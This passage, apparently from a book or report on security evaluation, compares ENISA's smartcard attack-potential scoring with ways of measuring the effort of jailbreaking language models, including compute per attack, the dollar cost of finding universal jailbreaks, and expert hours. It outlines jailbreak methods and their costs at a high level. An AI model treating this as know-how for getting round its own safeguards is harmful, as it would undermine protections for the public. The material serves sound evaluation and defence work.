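*Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) sets out the European rules for smartcards in enough detail to follow by hand. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published it for the EU version of the Common Criteria. The European Commission adopted an earlier version in January 2024. The European Cybersecurity Certification Group endorsed the second version in March 2025, but according to the document's legal notice, it is a draft that becomes binding only once the Commission adds it to the scheme's regulation.

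The general Common Criteria method treats an attack as one effort. For smartcards, ENISA splits that effort into identification and exploitation, because banks and other users need to know what happens once somebody posts a working script on the internet. Identification is the effort of devising the attack and showing that it works, and exploitation is the effort of repeating it on another card. Evaluators assume that a different attacker repeats the attack with step-by-step instructions from the first. ENISA calls this the worst case, since rival criminal gangs might not share what they know.

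Evaluators can record a hard discovery and an easy repetition separately, which partly answers Schneier's objection that repeating a sophisticated attack takes almost no effort. But they then add the two, so the total doesn't show the difference.

Each cell below gives the points for identification first and exploitation second:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months 6/10 |
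| Expertise | Layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive information 4/3; critical 6/5; the most closely held kind (critical+) 9/not practical |
| Access, in samples | Under 10: 0/0; under 30: 1/2; under 100: 2/4; over 100: 3/6 |
| Equipment | None 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; several kinds of bespoke 7/8 |
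| Open samples | Public or not needed 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (identification only) |

Elapsed time means the time an attacker would need, which may be longer than the evaluators spent. ENISA expects evaluators to attack a product for no more than about three months, so they have to extrapolate for longer attacks. To award the points for "over four months", they need measurements that show how the attack scales, not just a lucky success. An attack that takes too long to be useful counts as "not practical", but the cut-off depends on what the attacker wants. Extracting a lost card's keys in a week is useless if the issuer cancels them within days, but extracting a key that the whole system shares may be useful even after a year.

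When rating expertise, evaluators mainly distinguish a proficient attacker, who can follow an existing procedure and adjust its settings, from an expert, who can invent or adapt one. They rate the attack as if an outsider carried it out, so a tool that exists only in their own laboratory does not lower the score, even if it made their work easy.

The points for knowledge depend on how closely the developer guards the information. The developer shares restricted information with other companies under a non-disclosure agreement, limits sensitive information to particular teams, and limits critical+ information to a few individuals. Auditors visit the developer's sites to check the protection of sensitive and critical information, so labelling a file "secret" isn't enough to earn those points. This factor is hard to reconcile with Kerckhoffs' principle, because an attack can gain nine points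 when the design is secret and loses them if the design leaks.

Access counts the cards an attacker uses up or needs to examine. ENISA sets a ceiling above which the number is not practical. If the manufacturer makes n cards, the ceiling for identification is the lower of 2,000 and n/(1 + (log₁₀ n)²). For exploitation, it is the lower of 500 and n/(1 + (log₁₀ n)³). For a run of 20,000 cards, the ceilings are 1,025 for identification and 248 for exploitation.

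The equipment rating depends mainly on purchase price. Standard equipment costs up to €10,000, specialised equipment up to €200,000 and bespoke equipment more than that. A high-end graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs many AI models, counts as standard. ENISA allows evaluators to reconsider the bespoke category when an attacker could rent the equipment. This would matter when applying the table to AI, because attackers can rent large amounts of computing power by the hour.

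### One attack, scored

Suppose evaluators find that a precisely timed laser pulse makes an invented bank card skip its PIN check. They score the attack like this:

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three weeks: 3 | Two days: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge | Data sheet under a non-disclosure agreement: 2 | Script contains what is needed: 0 |
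| Access | 40 cards: 2 | 5 cards: 0 |
| Equipment | Laser workstation: 3 | Laser workstation: 4 |
| Open samples | None: 0 | Not allowed |
| Total | 15 | 10 |

The attack scores 25. Under ENISA's bands, a total of 15 or less earns no rating, 16 to 20 means the card resists attackers with Basic potential, 21 to 24 Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 Moderate, and 31 or more High. If this is the easiest attack, the card meets the requirement for AVA_VAN.4 but falls six points short of AVA_VAN.5.

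Now suppose a better script cuts the repetition from two days to 20 hours. Exploitation time falls from 4 points to 3, which lowers the total to 24, so the card drops to Enhanced-Basic and fails AVA_VAN.4. The attacker has saved little more than a day, but a reader who sees only the band would think the card had become much weaker.

Evaluators rate the minimum attack path, which is the easiest complete route to the attacker's goal. If I(p) and E(p) are the identification and exploitation points of an attack path p, the product's score is

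score = the smallest value of I(p) + E(p) over all the successful paths the evaluators know.

Rating a system by the lowest point total among successful attackers resembles looking for a minimal successful attacker, but the point scale fixes in advance how different kinds of effort compare. If two successful attackers are incomparable in the partial order, the one with the lower total is used for the rating.

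The calculation is more complicated when evaluators use open samples, which are special versions of the product that let them run their own test programs or bypass some protections. With an open sample, evaluators can quickly find the weak spot to target with the laser, without ruining dozens of cards. A real attacker would have to obtain a sample or work without one, so ENISA has evaluators calculate the score for both cases and normally take the lower result.

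Suppose that an open sample would cut identification to four days and fewer than ten cards, lowering the ordinary identification points from 15 to 12. If the developer releases such samples only under strict contracts, they count as sensitive and add 5 points. The total would then be 27, so the evaluators keep the original, lower total of 25. If other companies can get the samples by signing a non-disclosure agreement, the samples add only 2 points. The total is then 24, which puts the card one band lower.

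A similar product on the open market can sometimes substitute for an open sample. ENISA calls this a sibling product and requires the developer to consider whether an attacker could use one. For a learned system, the nearest equivalent is probably an openly released model from the same family, which an attacker could use as a surrogate. An evaluation that omits such models may overstate the effort needed to devise an attack.

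### Fake fingers and printed faces

Among learned systems, fingerprint and face recognition have the most developed scheme of this kind. Many of these systems include a liveness detector, which is meant to distinguish a real finger or face from a copy. The international standard ISO/IEC 19989 extends Common Criteria evaluation to biometric systems, and one part covers attacks that use fakes.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets standards for logging in without passwords, sorts fakes into levels by how long they take to make, what expertise and equipment they need, and how hard it is to obtain the victim's features. A level A fake, such as a printed photograph of a face, takes less than a day and no special skill. A level B fake, such as a finger moulded in silicone, takes up to a week and some proficiency. A level C fake, such as a realistic mask, takes an expert longer than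 a week.

The first version of FIDO's requirements had laboratories test each system with six kinds of level A fake and eight kinds of level B fake. The system had to accept each kind less than 20% of the time. The limit applied to each kind separately, so a system that rejected every printed photograph still failed if it accepted silicone fingers too often.

FIDO's levels are close to attacker profiles, because each one describes a combination of time, skill and equipment that a reader can picture. The 20% limit works as a success threshold, but it is lenient if the attacker can try again. With a fake that works 19% of the time, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, so a buyer would want to know how many attempts a device allows before it locks.

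### The smartcard table on an online service

The smartcard factors fail for the cheque service from the previous section, although they look general enough to cover any learned system. At a success threshold of 50%, the service had three minimal attackers: one with labels and 100,000 queries per cheque; one with scores, similar data and 10,000 queries; and one with the weights and 100 queries.

To score the three attackers, suppose that the first two are proficient and take three weeks to devise their attacks, while the third is an expert who takes four days. Banks share similar cheque photographs only under non-disclosure agreements, and the vendor guards the weights as critical information. All three attackers use an ordinary computer. At one query a second, the first takes about 28 hours to repeat the attack and the second about three. The third finishes within an hour, including the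 offline computation. With a script, a layman can repeat the attacks.

| Factor | Labels, 100,000 queries | Scores and similar data, 10,000 queries | Weights, 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 3 + 4 | 3 + 3 | 2 + 0 |
| Expertise | 2 + 0 | 2 + 0 | 5 + 0 |
| Knowledge | 0 + 0 | 2 + 0 | 6 + 0 |
| Access | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Equipment | 1 + 2 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 2 |
| Total | 12 | 13 | 16 |

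The attacker with labels has the lowest total, so the minimum attack path scores 12 and the service receives no rating. At the prices in the previous section, the attacker with scores and similar data was the cheapest, at $600 against $1,000. Which attacker has the lowest total therefore depends on whether effort is measured in points or dollars, and the difference in points is too small to mean much.

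The main problem is the access row, which contains only zeros because the attackers never use up a physical sample. The number of queries, which the bank can limit, affects the total only through the time it takes to send them. If the service answered a hundred queries a second, the first attacker would finish in 17 minutes and the total would fall from 12 to 8.

Counting each query as a sample would be worse. ENISA's ceiling for exploitation never exceeds 500 samples, so an attack that needs 10,000 queries would count as not practical. Under the smartcard rules, a single "not practical" means a rating of High, so the service would get the best possible rating even though a laptop can complete the attack in an afternoon. The ceiling makes sense for cards, which a thief has to obtain one at a time, but anyone rating an online system would need new categories and points for queries.

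### Schemes made for AI systems

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes a largely automated risk assessment for learned systems. The system's owner chooses a type of attacker, such as an employee or a customer, and answers a questionnaire. Some questions are about feasibility, such as how easily this attacker could manipulate the model's inputs through its programming interface, and others are about how much harm an attack would do. The answers become numbers between zero and one, which the software matches to a list of attacks, each linked to the conditions it needs and the damage it can cause. The software then estimates success rates from published experiments on similar systems and ranks the attacks by risk.

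Shapira and colleagues tried the method on six real applications, including an email security system, and report strong agreement with specialists' judgements. A system owner can use it without knowing how the attacks work. It measures something different from a resilience level, because the owner chooses the attacker at the start. To look for the weakest attacker who could succeed, the owner would have to repeat the questionnaire for progressively weaker attackers. Even then, the success rates would come from other people's systems. A language model rewrites the questions to suit each application, which probably makes them easier to answer but could make scores harder to compare between applications.

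The indicator in Campus Cyber and Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026) is much simpler. It comes from a working group of two French organisations, one for cybersecurity and one for AI, and rates how easy an attack is:

technical ease = (time spent + resources + expertise + knowledge + access) / 5

Each criterion gets from 1 to 3 points, with 3 being the easiest for the attacker. An attack that takes several weeks or months gets 1 for time, while one that takes between a few hours and a day gets 3. An attack that only an administrator can carry out gets 1 for access, while one open to the general public gets 3. The working group averages the scores and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. In its example, an attacker corrupts a public chatbot by feeding it bad material for retraining, which gets 3 on every criterion and 3 overall.

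An average lets easy criteria make up for a hard one, sometimes absurdly. Suppose an attack is quick and cheap and needs no expertise or special knowledge, but only an administrator can carry it out. Its scores are 3, 3, 3, 3 and 1, which average 2.6 and round up to 3. The indicator is therefore the same for this attack as for one that any member of the public could carry out. The same happens if the only obstacle is that the attack needs a state's resources.

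The indicator also separates most attacks poorly. Five criteria with three possible scores each give 243 combinations, and 201 of them, or about 83%, round to 2. Campus Cyber and Hub France IA describe the analysis as "purely subjective" and ask readers to adapt it to their own organisations. That may be reasonable for a first discussion of risks inside a company, but two companies that adapt the scales can't compare their results.

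Jailbreaks now have a draft scoring system too, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which Anthropic published when it redeployed its model Claude Fable 5. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* dates the announcement to 30 June 2026 and considers what designers of such a scale could learn from CVSS, the system security teams commonly use to rate the severity of software flaws.

The scale covers jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks, and it adds up scores on four axes:

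- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks on which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique in the first place.

The last two axes roughly match the smartcard distinction between exploitation and identification, but more points here mean a worse jailbreak, whereas on a smartcard they mean a harder attack. Anthropic also separates two kinds of expertise that other schemes tend to merge. Skill with language models affects ease of weaponization, while capability gain depends on whether the output helps a cybersecurity expert or only a novice.

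The sum gives a provisional level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. Assessors can raise the level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

The sum includes capability gain, so it isn't a measure of attacker effort. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today any scanner detects it, so the capability gain and the level are zero, even though the jailbreak would be no harder to carry out than before.

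A resilience level avoids this by setting the attacker's goal separately. If the goal is to make the model find a particular kind of flaw, the weakest attacker who can succeed stays the same when another tool becomes able to find it too. A company deciding which jailbreak to fix first has good reason to prefer Anthropic's scale, since an easy jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new can wait. Someone who wants to know how well the safeguards hold needs the two effort axes on their own.

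The idea is spreading. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, had proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment.

### What adding takes for granted

In a sum, a point counts the same wherever it comes from. Two invented attacks on a smartcard show how much information this can lose. In the first, experts from several fields work for over a month with sensitive documents, 20 cards and specialised equipment to extract a master key that every card shares. Identification scores 5 for time, 7 for expertise, 4 for knowledge, 1 for access and 3 for equipment, or 20 in all. Exploitation scores 0 because ENISA awards no points for it once the script contains a key that opens every card.

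In the second attack, a proficient attacker can devise the method in less than a day with an ordinary computer, which scores 4. But the method works on only a small share of cards, so repeating it takes over a month and 50 samples. That scores 8 for time, 2 for expertise, 4 for access and 2 for equipment. These 16 points bring the total to 20 again.

Both cards get a Basic rating. A few very capable people could carry out a disastrous attack on the first, which anyone with the key could then repeat. Many people could start an attack on the second, but each success would be slow and expensive. A bank would protect the two cards differently, perhaps by giving every card its own key in the first case and watching for bulk purchases of cards in the second.

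The weights matter as much as the addition. Suppose one attacker has no expertise and needs over a month, while another is an expert who needs less than a day, and they are otherwise alike. In the identification column, the layman scores 5 and the expert 6, so the expert's attack counts as harder. In the exploitation column, they score 8 and 7, and the order reverses. There may be a good reason for this, since delay hurts a thief more when a bank can block the stolen card, but the reversal comes entirely from a judgement about how many points a month is worth.

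ENISA's rules draw on experience from smartcard evaluations and on advice from the smartcard industry. The evaluators and industry advisers are well placed to know what an attack involves, but some work for companies whose products the rules will rate. Assigning more points to confidential design information, for example, would help any company that keeps its designs secret.

Simple addition also assumes that the factors don't overlap. Expensive equipment usually requires a skilled operator, and ENISA notes that an attacker may hire the two together. The attack then gets points for both equipment and expertise, although the attacker made a single purchase. Time and expertise also overlap, because an expert often finishes sooner. Adding points for both makes sense only if evaluators rate the same attacker on each, rather than combining an expert's skill with the time a beginner would need.

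The smartcard rules contain several corrections for cases where a plain sum would mislead. If an attack needs two kinds of knowledge, evaluators normally count only the more closely guarded one. An attack that uses bespoke equipment should be rated at least Moderate. A single factor marked "not practical" overrides the sum. This prevents the mistake in the French indicator, where four easy criteria can outweigh an obstacle that almost nobody could overcome. These corrections make the results more sensible, but each requires another judgement.

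### The case for a total

Certifiers have a practical reason to accept these problems. A buyer choosing between two cards from different laboratories needs results on the same scale. With a published table, laboratories at least have to justify their ratings in the same terms. The table also makes disagreements specific, because a developer who thinks a rating is too low can dispute a single factor, for instance by arguing that the attack takes five weeks instead of three.

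Under the smartcard rules, evaluators have to defend each value in their report, and the developer can challenge the calculation before certification. If the dispute is over a well-founded extrapolation, the evaluators do more testing, which can't replace other planned tests. If the parties still disagree, the certification body decides.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave describes how AI companies respond to jailbreak reports from FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers before release. The developers listen, but they dispute how severe a finding is, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. A shared scale wouldn't settle these disputes, but both sides would have to say which score they disagreed with. An outside body would still have to make the final decision, because a company that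 scores jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in the result.

One weakness of the smartcard procedure is that the developer usually gains from a higher score, while the rules give buyers no equivalent right to argue for a lower one. This leaves the certification body to resist pressure from the developer. Publishing the points for each factor would help, as long as it didn't reveal how to carry out the attack. A bank could then apply its own weights and distinguish the attack on the shared master key from the slow attack on single cards, even though both score 20.

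## Measuring attacker effort in compute, money and working time

A point score depends on somebody's judgement of how many points a month or an expert is worth. People who test language models have tried to avoid this by directly measuring the computation an attack needs, the money the attacker spends, or the hours an expert works before the attack succeeds. A model can look strong on one of these measures and weak on another.

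### Counting the arithmetic

Jailbreak tests usually give every attack the same number of queries. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, object that a single step of one attack can require far more computation than a step of another. They count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the elementary calculations a processor performs. A language model with n parameters needs roughly 2nL FLOPs to process L tokens. The paper's total covers the target model, any second model that helps the attacker, and the model that judges whether an answer is harmful. Unlike running time, this total does not depend on the processor's speed.

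Suppose the attacker may take up to λ steps on each of N requests and stops working on a request once the attack succeeds. The risk, R(λ), is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within λ steps. The average compute per request is

C(λ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ [c(1) + c(2) + … + c(min(λ, tᵢ))]

where c(t) is the cost of step t and tᵢ is the step at which the attack first succeeds on request i. If it never succeeds, all λ steps count. Plotting R against C as λ grows gives the risk-compute curve. The compute needed to reach a risk threshold τ is the point at which the curve first gets that high:

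C@τ = the smallest C(λ) for which R(λ) ≥ τ

Suppose an attacker tries four requests, and each step uses 2 TFLOPs (trillion FLOPs). The attack succeeds on one request at the first step, on another at the third, and never on the other two. With one step allowed, the risk is 25% and the average compute is 2 TFLOPs. With three steps allowed, the risk is 50% and the attacker uses 2, 6, 6 and 6 TFLOPs, an average of 5. The compute to 50% risk is therefore 5 TFLOPs. This average includes the two failures, so the attacker used 10 TFLOPs per success.

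Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three attacks on 200 harmful requests, with at most ten queries per request, and repeated everything ten times. The gradient-based attack uses the model's weights to search for a better prompt. In the refinement attack, a second language model rewrites the request after each refusal, while the template attack picks from a set of ready-made disguises. Against three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of openly released models, the attacks needed these amounts of compute to reach 50% risk:

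| Parameters | Gradient-based attack | Refinement attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 TFLOPs | 15.5 TFLOPs | 8.2 TFLOPs |
| 3 billion | 173.7 TFLOPs | 33.9 TFLOPs | 13.4 TFLOPs |
| 7 billion | 399.7 TFLOPs | 38.9 TFLOPs | 22.8 TFLOPs |

### The cheapest attack sets the minimum

Between the smallest model and the largest, the gradient-based attack became about 20 times more expensive and the template attack only 2.8 times. Testers who had tried only the gradient-based attack would have reported a twentyfold gain in security. But an attacker who has the weights can also use templates, and will if they are cheaper. For an attacker profile c, let A(c) again be the set of attacks that profile can carry out. Then

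cost to break for c = the smallest C@τ of any attack in A(c)

If a defender made the gradient-based attack on the largest model require a thousand times as much compute, this minimum would stay at 22.8 TFLOPs. Blocking every template would raise it only to 38.9 TFLOPs, the compute needed for the refinement attack. Trying another attack can lower the minimum but never raise it.

The choice of attack can even reverse a conclusion. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, with a version given extra safety training. The gradient-based attack never reached 50% risk against the ordinary model within ten steps, but it reached that level against the safety-trained one with only 189.0 TFLOPs. Judged by that attack alone, the training made the model easier to attack. The template attack needed the least compute against both versions, and the amount rose from 21.2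 to 24.5 TFLOPs after the training, so the training helped slightly. Against the safety-trained model, the template attack needed about five times as much compute for harassment as for cybercrime, which is another reason to name the attacker's goal before giving a compute figure.

In another family, Tulu 3, the minimum rose and then fell during training. The template attack needed 9.2 TFLOPs against the raw model and 52.4 after the model was trained on example answers. Two later stages lowered this to 40.9 and then 25.7. Developers normally release the final version, which here took about half as much compute to break as the version from two stages earlier.

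The compute an attack needs depends on the model's size as well as its resistance. By the formula, a model with 14 times as many parameters takes 14 times as much compute to run, so the gradient-based attack would have needed much more compute even if the larger model had been broken in as few steps. The larger model did resist better, since the share of requests broken within ten steps fell from 99% to 73%, but part of the twentyfold increase in compute comes from its size. On a hosted service, the vendor runs the model and the attacker pays the vendor's price per token.

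The absolute figures also need care. The judge has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens per verdict, so by the formula each verdict takes around 30 TFLOPs. That is more than the 8.2 TFLOPs listed for the entire template attack on the smallest model, so the two figures seem inconsistent. The comparison between attacks on the largest model still holds, because the template attack would take far less compute even with a few verdicts added.

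These amounts are all too small to stop an attacker. Running the gradient-based attack on all 200 requests took between 3 and 10 hours on a single graphics processor, or at most three minutes per request. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters. They did not test adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence, so a determined attacker might do better.

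### What a reusable jailbreak costs

Ehghaghi and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows which attack to use. In practice, an attacker may first have to pay for many failed attempts. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the cost of that search. They work with FAR.AI, the non-profit whose complaints about jailbreak disclosure came up earlier, and their July 2026 report covers the flagship models of four companies.

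They broke jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, most adapted from public sources, which can combine in more than 100 million ways. Software drew 1,000 combinations, or variants, at random. One experienced tester put together another 500, choosing combinations that tend to work. There were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyberattacks.

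Running every variant on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues tested each variant in up to three rounds per domain. To pass, a variant had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. They call a variant that passes the last round a universal jailbreak and count it once, however many domains it works in.

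| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Average cost of finding one at random | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | No estimate, only a lower bound | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | No estimate, only a lower bound | 0 |

The lower bound is about $14,000, and it applies only to searches of this kind. The technical results don't support the claim in FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 works across every domain tested. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology with either method, and a variant needed to succeed in only one domain to count.

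The tests left out every attack that adapts to the target's responses over repeated attempts. The researchers acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, but running them across so many variants and requests would have been prohibitively expensive. The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore apply to an attacker who works through a fixed list. The tests also covered only direct conversation with a model, not agents that use tools.

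The automated grading probably made the 75% rule stricter than it looks. People checked a sample of 600 responses and found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the successes and wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failures. If those rates held everywhere, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the graders missed a third of the successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would be expected to score about 67% and fail. The errors can't be that uniform, because ten expert-guided variants passed in biology against an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of resilience than the same result would be in cyberattacks, where the graders missed only 11.4% of the successes.

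FAR.AI turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer's safeguards must stop every known or easily discovered jailbreak of these kinds from reliably producing usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues set the standard at what developers can achieve with publicly described defences that competitors already use, and they say that meeting it doesn't make a model secure. The prices date from July 2026, and FAR.AI plans to revise the standard and test new models as they appear.

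### Two ways to work out the price

The $58 is a simple average. FAR.AI divided the roughly $3,700 it had spent on random search against Grok 4.5 by the 63 jailbreaks it found. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues calculate the expected cost of finding one universal jailbreak in one domain and confirming that it works, which is closer to what an attacker would want to know.

Their attacker takes variants in random order and tries each on 8 requests. If a variant works on at least half, the attacker extends the test to 103 requests, and stops at the first variant that passes with 75%. A test of that size can usually tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. The expected cost is

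cost = p × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V / W) × D

In this formula, p is the price of a query and s is the average chance that a variant passes the short test. V is the number of variants and W is the sum of their chances of passing both tests, so V/W is roughly how many variants the attacker tries. D corrects for near-duplicates. It equals 1 if the successful variants have nothing in common and increases as they become more similar.

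Suppose a query costs 2 cents, a tenth of the variants pass the short test, W is 20 out of 1,000 variants, and D is 1.5. The attacker makes 17.5 queries per variant on average and tries 50 variants. The expected cost is 0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 1.5, or about $26.

For Grok 4.5, this method, used in the appendix, gives $102 in the chemical domain, $136 in the radiological and nuclear domain, $164 for explosives and $206 for cyberattacks. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro are $307, $393, $316 and $581. The simple average used in the launch statement ranks the models in the same order, but it makes cyberattacks Grok 4.5's weakest domain, at $24. In the appendix they are the most expensive of the four domains in which the search found anything, so a developer deciding what to fix first would reach opposite conclusions from the two methods.

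The correction for near-duplicates may be partly responsible, and it is questionable. If the attacker draws variants at random from a fixed pool, ten near-copies of one working jailbreak are as easy to hit as ten unrelated working jailbreaks. The correction makes more sense for an attacker with slightly different tools, who may lack something that all ten near-copies require. It would also be relevant to a developer, who could probably fix all ten near-copies at once.

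Timm and colleagues also report that the estimated cost falls as the required success rate rises, because a stricter requirement takes fewer requests to confirm. This is strange for a measure of resilience, since a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests also meets a 60% requirement, so the harder goal should never be cheaper to meet. It happens because the formula includes the cost of confirming the success rate as well as the cost of the jailbreak, and most criminals would settle for less certainty than a researcher.

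The cost also depends on the attacker's strategy. For Grok 4.5, the median cost across the five domains is $925 if the attacker skips the short test, $164 with the standard settings and $120 with a stricter short test. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it is $393 with the standard settings and $285 with the cheapest strategy tested. As with attacks, a report of the minimum should use the cheapest strategy, so the figures should be $120 and $285.

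### Hours of expert work

Human testers usually report time. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute gives the time its own specialists needed to find a universal jailbreak. Its standard for success includes quality: the jailbreak has to extract forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would provide it. By then the institute had found such jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The times varied a great deal, and a talk by one of its researchers, Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, puts approximate numbers on two more of the differences:

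| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, both attacked for biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One system, other harmful requests against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Recent systems from two providers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

The institute attributes these gaps mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. In a public competition it ran with Gray Swan AI, a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attack. Models with openly released weights remained quick to break, since an attacker can remove the trained refusals and switch off any monitoring.

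The fortyfold increase in the table's first comparison is the institute's headline result, but it compares two different kinds of work. The 10 minutes covered finding and applying a vulnerability that was already public, while the 7 hours covered inventing a new jailbreak. In smartcard evaluation terms, the first is close to exploitation and the second is mostly identification. If somebody published the new jailbreak and the company didn't fix it, the next attacker might also need only 10 minutes.

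Davies himself calls time "a pretty rough metric". Each figure comes from one team that has spent years on this work, and a lucky first idea could shorten the time considerably. The team also keeps improving, and Davies says that whenever defenders make progress, the attackers develop more sophisticated methods. The institute's team could therefore probably do more in an hour in late 2025 than it could a year earlier, so comparing hours across years may understate how much the defences have improved.

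### When the units disagree

GPT-5.6 Sol got the best possible result in FAR.AI's test. But according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing on the model's family, often within hours, and some worked throughout long autonomous tasks. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

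The results are compatible because the attackers were so different. FAR.AI's random search had ordinary access to the released model and no expertise in choosing variants. The institute's specialists could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and saw in real time how the filters classified their attempts. If such a specialist costs $200 an hour and needs eight hours, the attack costs $1,600, about a ninth of the $14,000 lower bound for random search. That bound can still be correct for random search, but it isn't the minimum cost of breaking the model. The $1,600 isn't the minimum either if an attacker can't buy the specialist's view of the filters.

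### What each unit leaves out

Neither compute nor money measures the attacker's expertise. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random variants were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of those the expert chose. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46.2%. FAR.AI's prices exclude the expert's years of experience. They also assume access to FAR.AI's toolkit, which specialists built, so even the random attacker relies on some expertise that isn't counted. Working time doesn't account for expertise either. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than 7 hours but gives no figure, so nobody can convert expert hours into novice hours.

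A large amount of compute doesn't necessarily make up for a lack of expertise. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Its best jailbreak solved 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark before OpenAI added further defences, and none afterwards. The institute's specialists still found other universal jailbreaks within hours. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the specialists and the automated searches may have faced different versions of the safeguards, but they do show that the 700,000 GPU-hours measure the testers' search effort, not the minimum an attack requires.

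Compute can be an incomplete measure even of search effort. For its later model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports about 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of its automated testing. That figure covers the model under attack but not the models that attacked it, and OpenAI adds that its attack methods had become more efficient. The two totals therefore don't show that Astra received less than a third of the scrutiny the earlier model did.

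Access affects which attacks are possible, but compute, money and working time don't record it. The gradient-based attack needs the weights, so an outsider can't run it on a hosted model. The outsider can run it on a small open model instead and hope that the resulting prompts also work on the hosted one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues tried this kind of transfer, prompts from a model with 0.5 billion parameters succeeded on 15% of requests to one with 8 billion. A rating that requires success on 50% of requests would therefore put the effort for this attack at infinity, while one that requires only 10% would put it low. Testers' hours can understate the effort an outsider would need, because testers may have access that outsiders lack. When the institute examined OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards, it received prototypes of them and versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and OpenAI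 switched off certain defences so that the testers could study others separately. An outsider would have to work without this access or spend time making up for it.

The published figures also leave out the risk of getting caught. The first round of FAR.AI's random search sent 40 harmful requests through each of 1,000 variants, or 40,000 requests per model. OpenAI's system cards describe a system that flags accounts for such behaviour and can restrict or ban them. For Grok 4.5, the first round took about 635 requests for each universal jailbreak found. If a vendor banned an account after 100 such requests and a new account cost $20, the attacker would need seven accounts and pay $140 on top of the $58. The risk of a police investigation is harder to price and would deter some attackers more than others. An attacker who can develop a jailbreak on their own computer and use it only once against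 the service avoids most of this risk, even if the jailbreak takes more compute.

The three units also differ in whether they count the effort of devising an attack or of reusing it. Ehghaghi and colleagues start counting after someone else has invented the attack, and they count every request separately. FAR.AI counts the effort of finding a jailbreak that then works on most requests in a domain, and the institute's hours likewise measure the work of producing something reusable. If devising an attack takes effort d and each use takes effort r, using it n times takes d + nr. Suppose one attack takes an expert 7 hours at $200 an hour and then costs $1 per request, while another needs no preparation but costs $20 per request. The second is cheaper for up to 73 requests, and the first is cheaper from 74 onwards. An attacker who can copy the first attack from a website avoids the $1,400 of preparation,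 so for them it is cheaper from the first request.

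## Searching for the minimum by strengthening the attacker in steps

Testers can measure the effort an attack takes in compute, money and working time, but they still have to decide which attackers to test. The obvious method is to start with a weak attacker and add capabilities until an attack works. This finds a successful attacker, but not necessarily a minimal one, and it can miss others who succeed in a different way.

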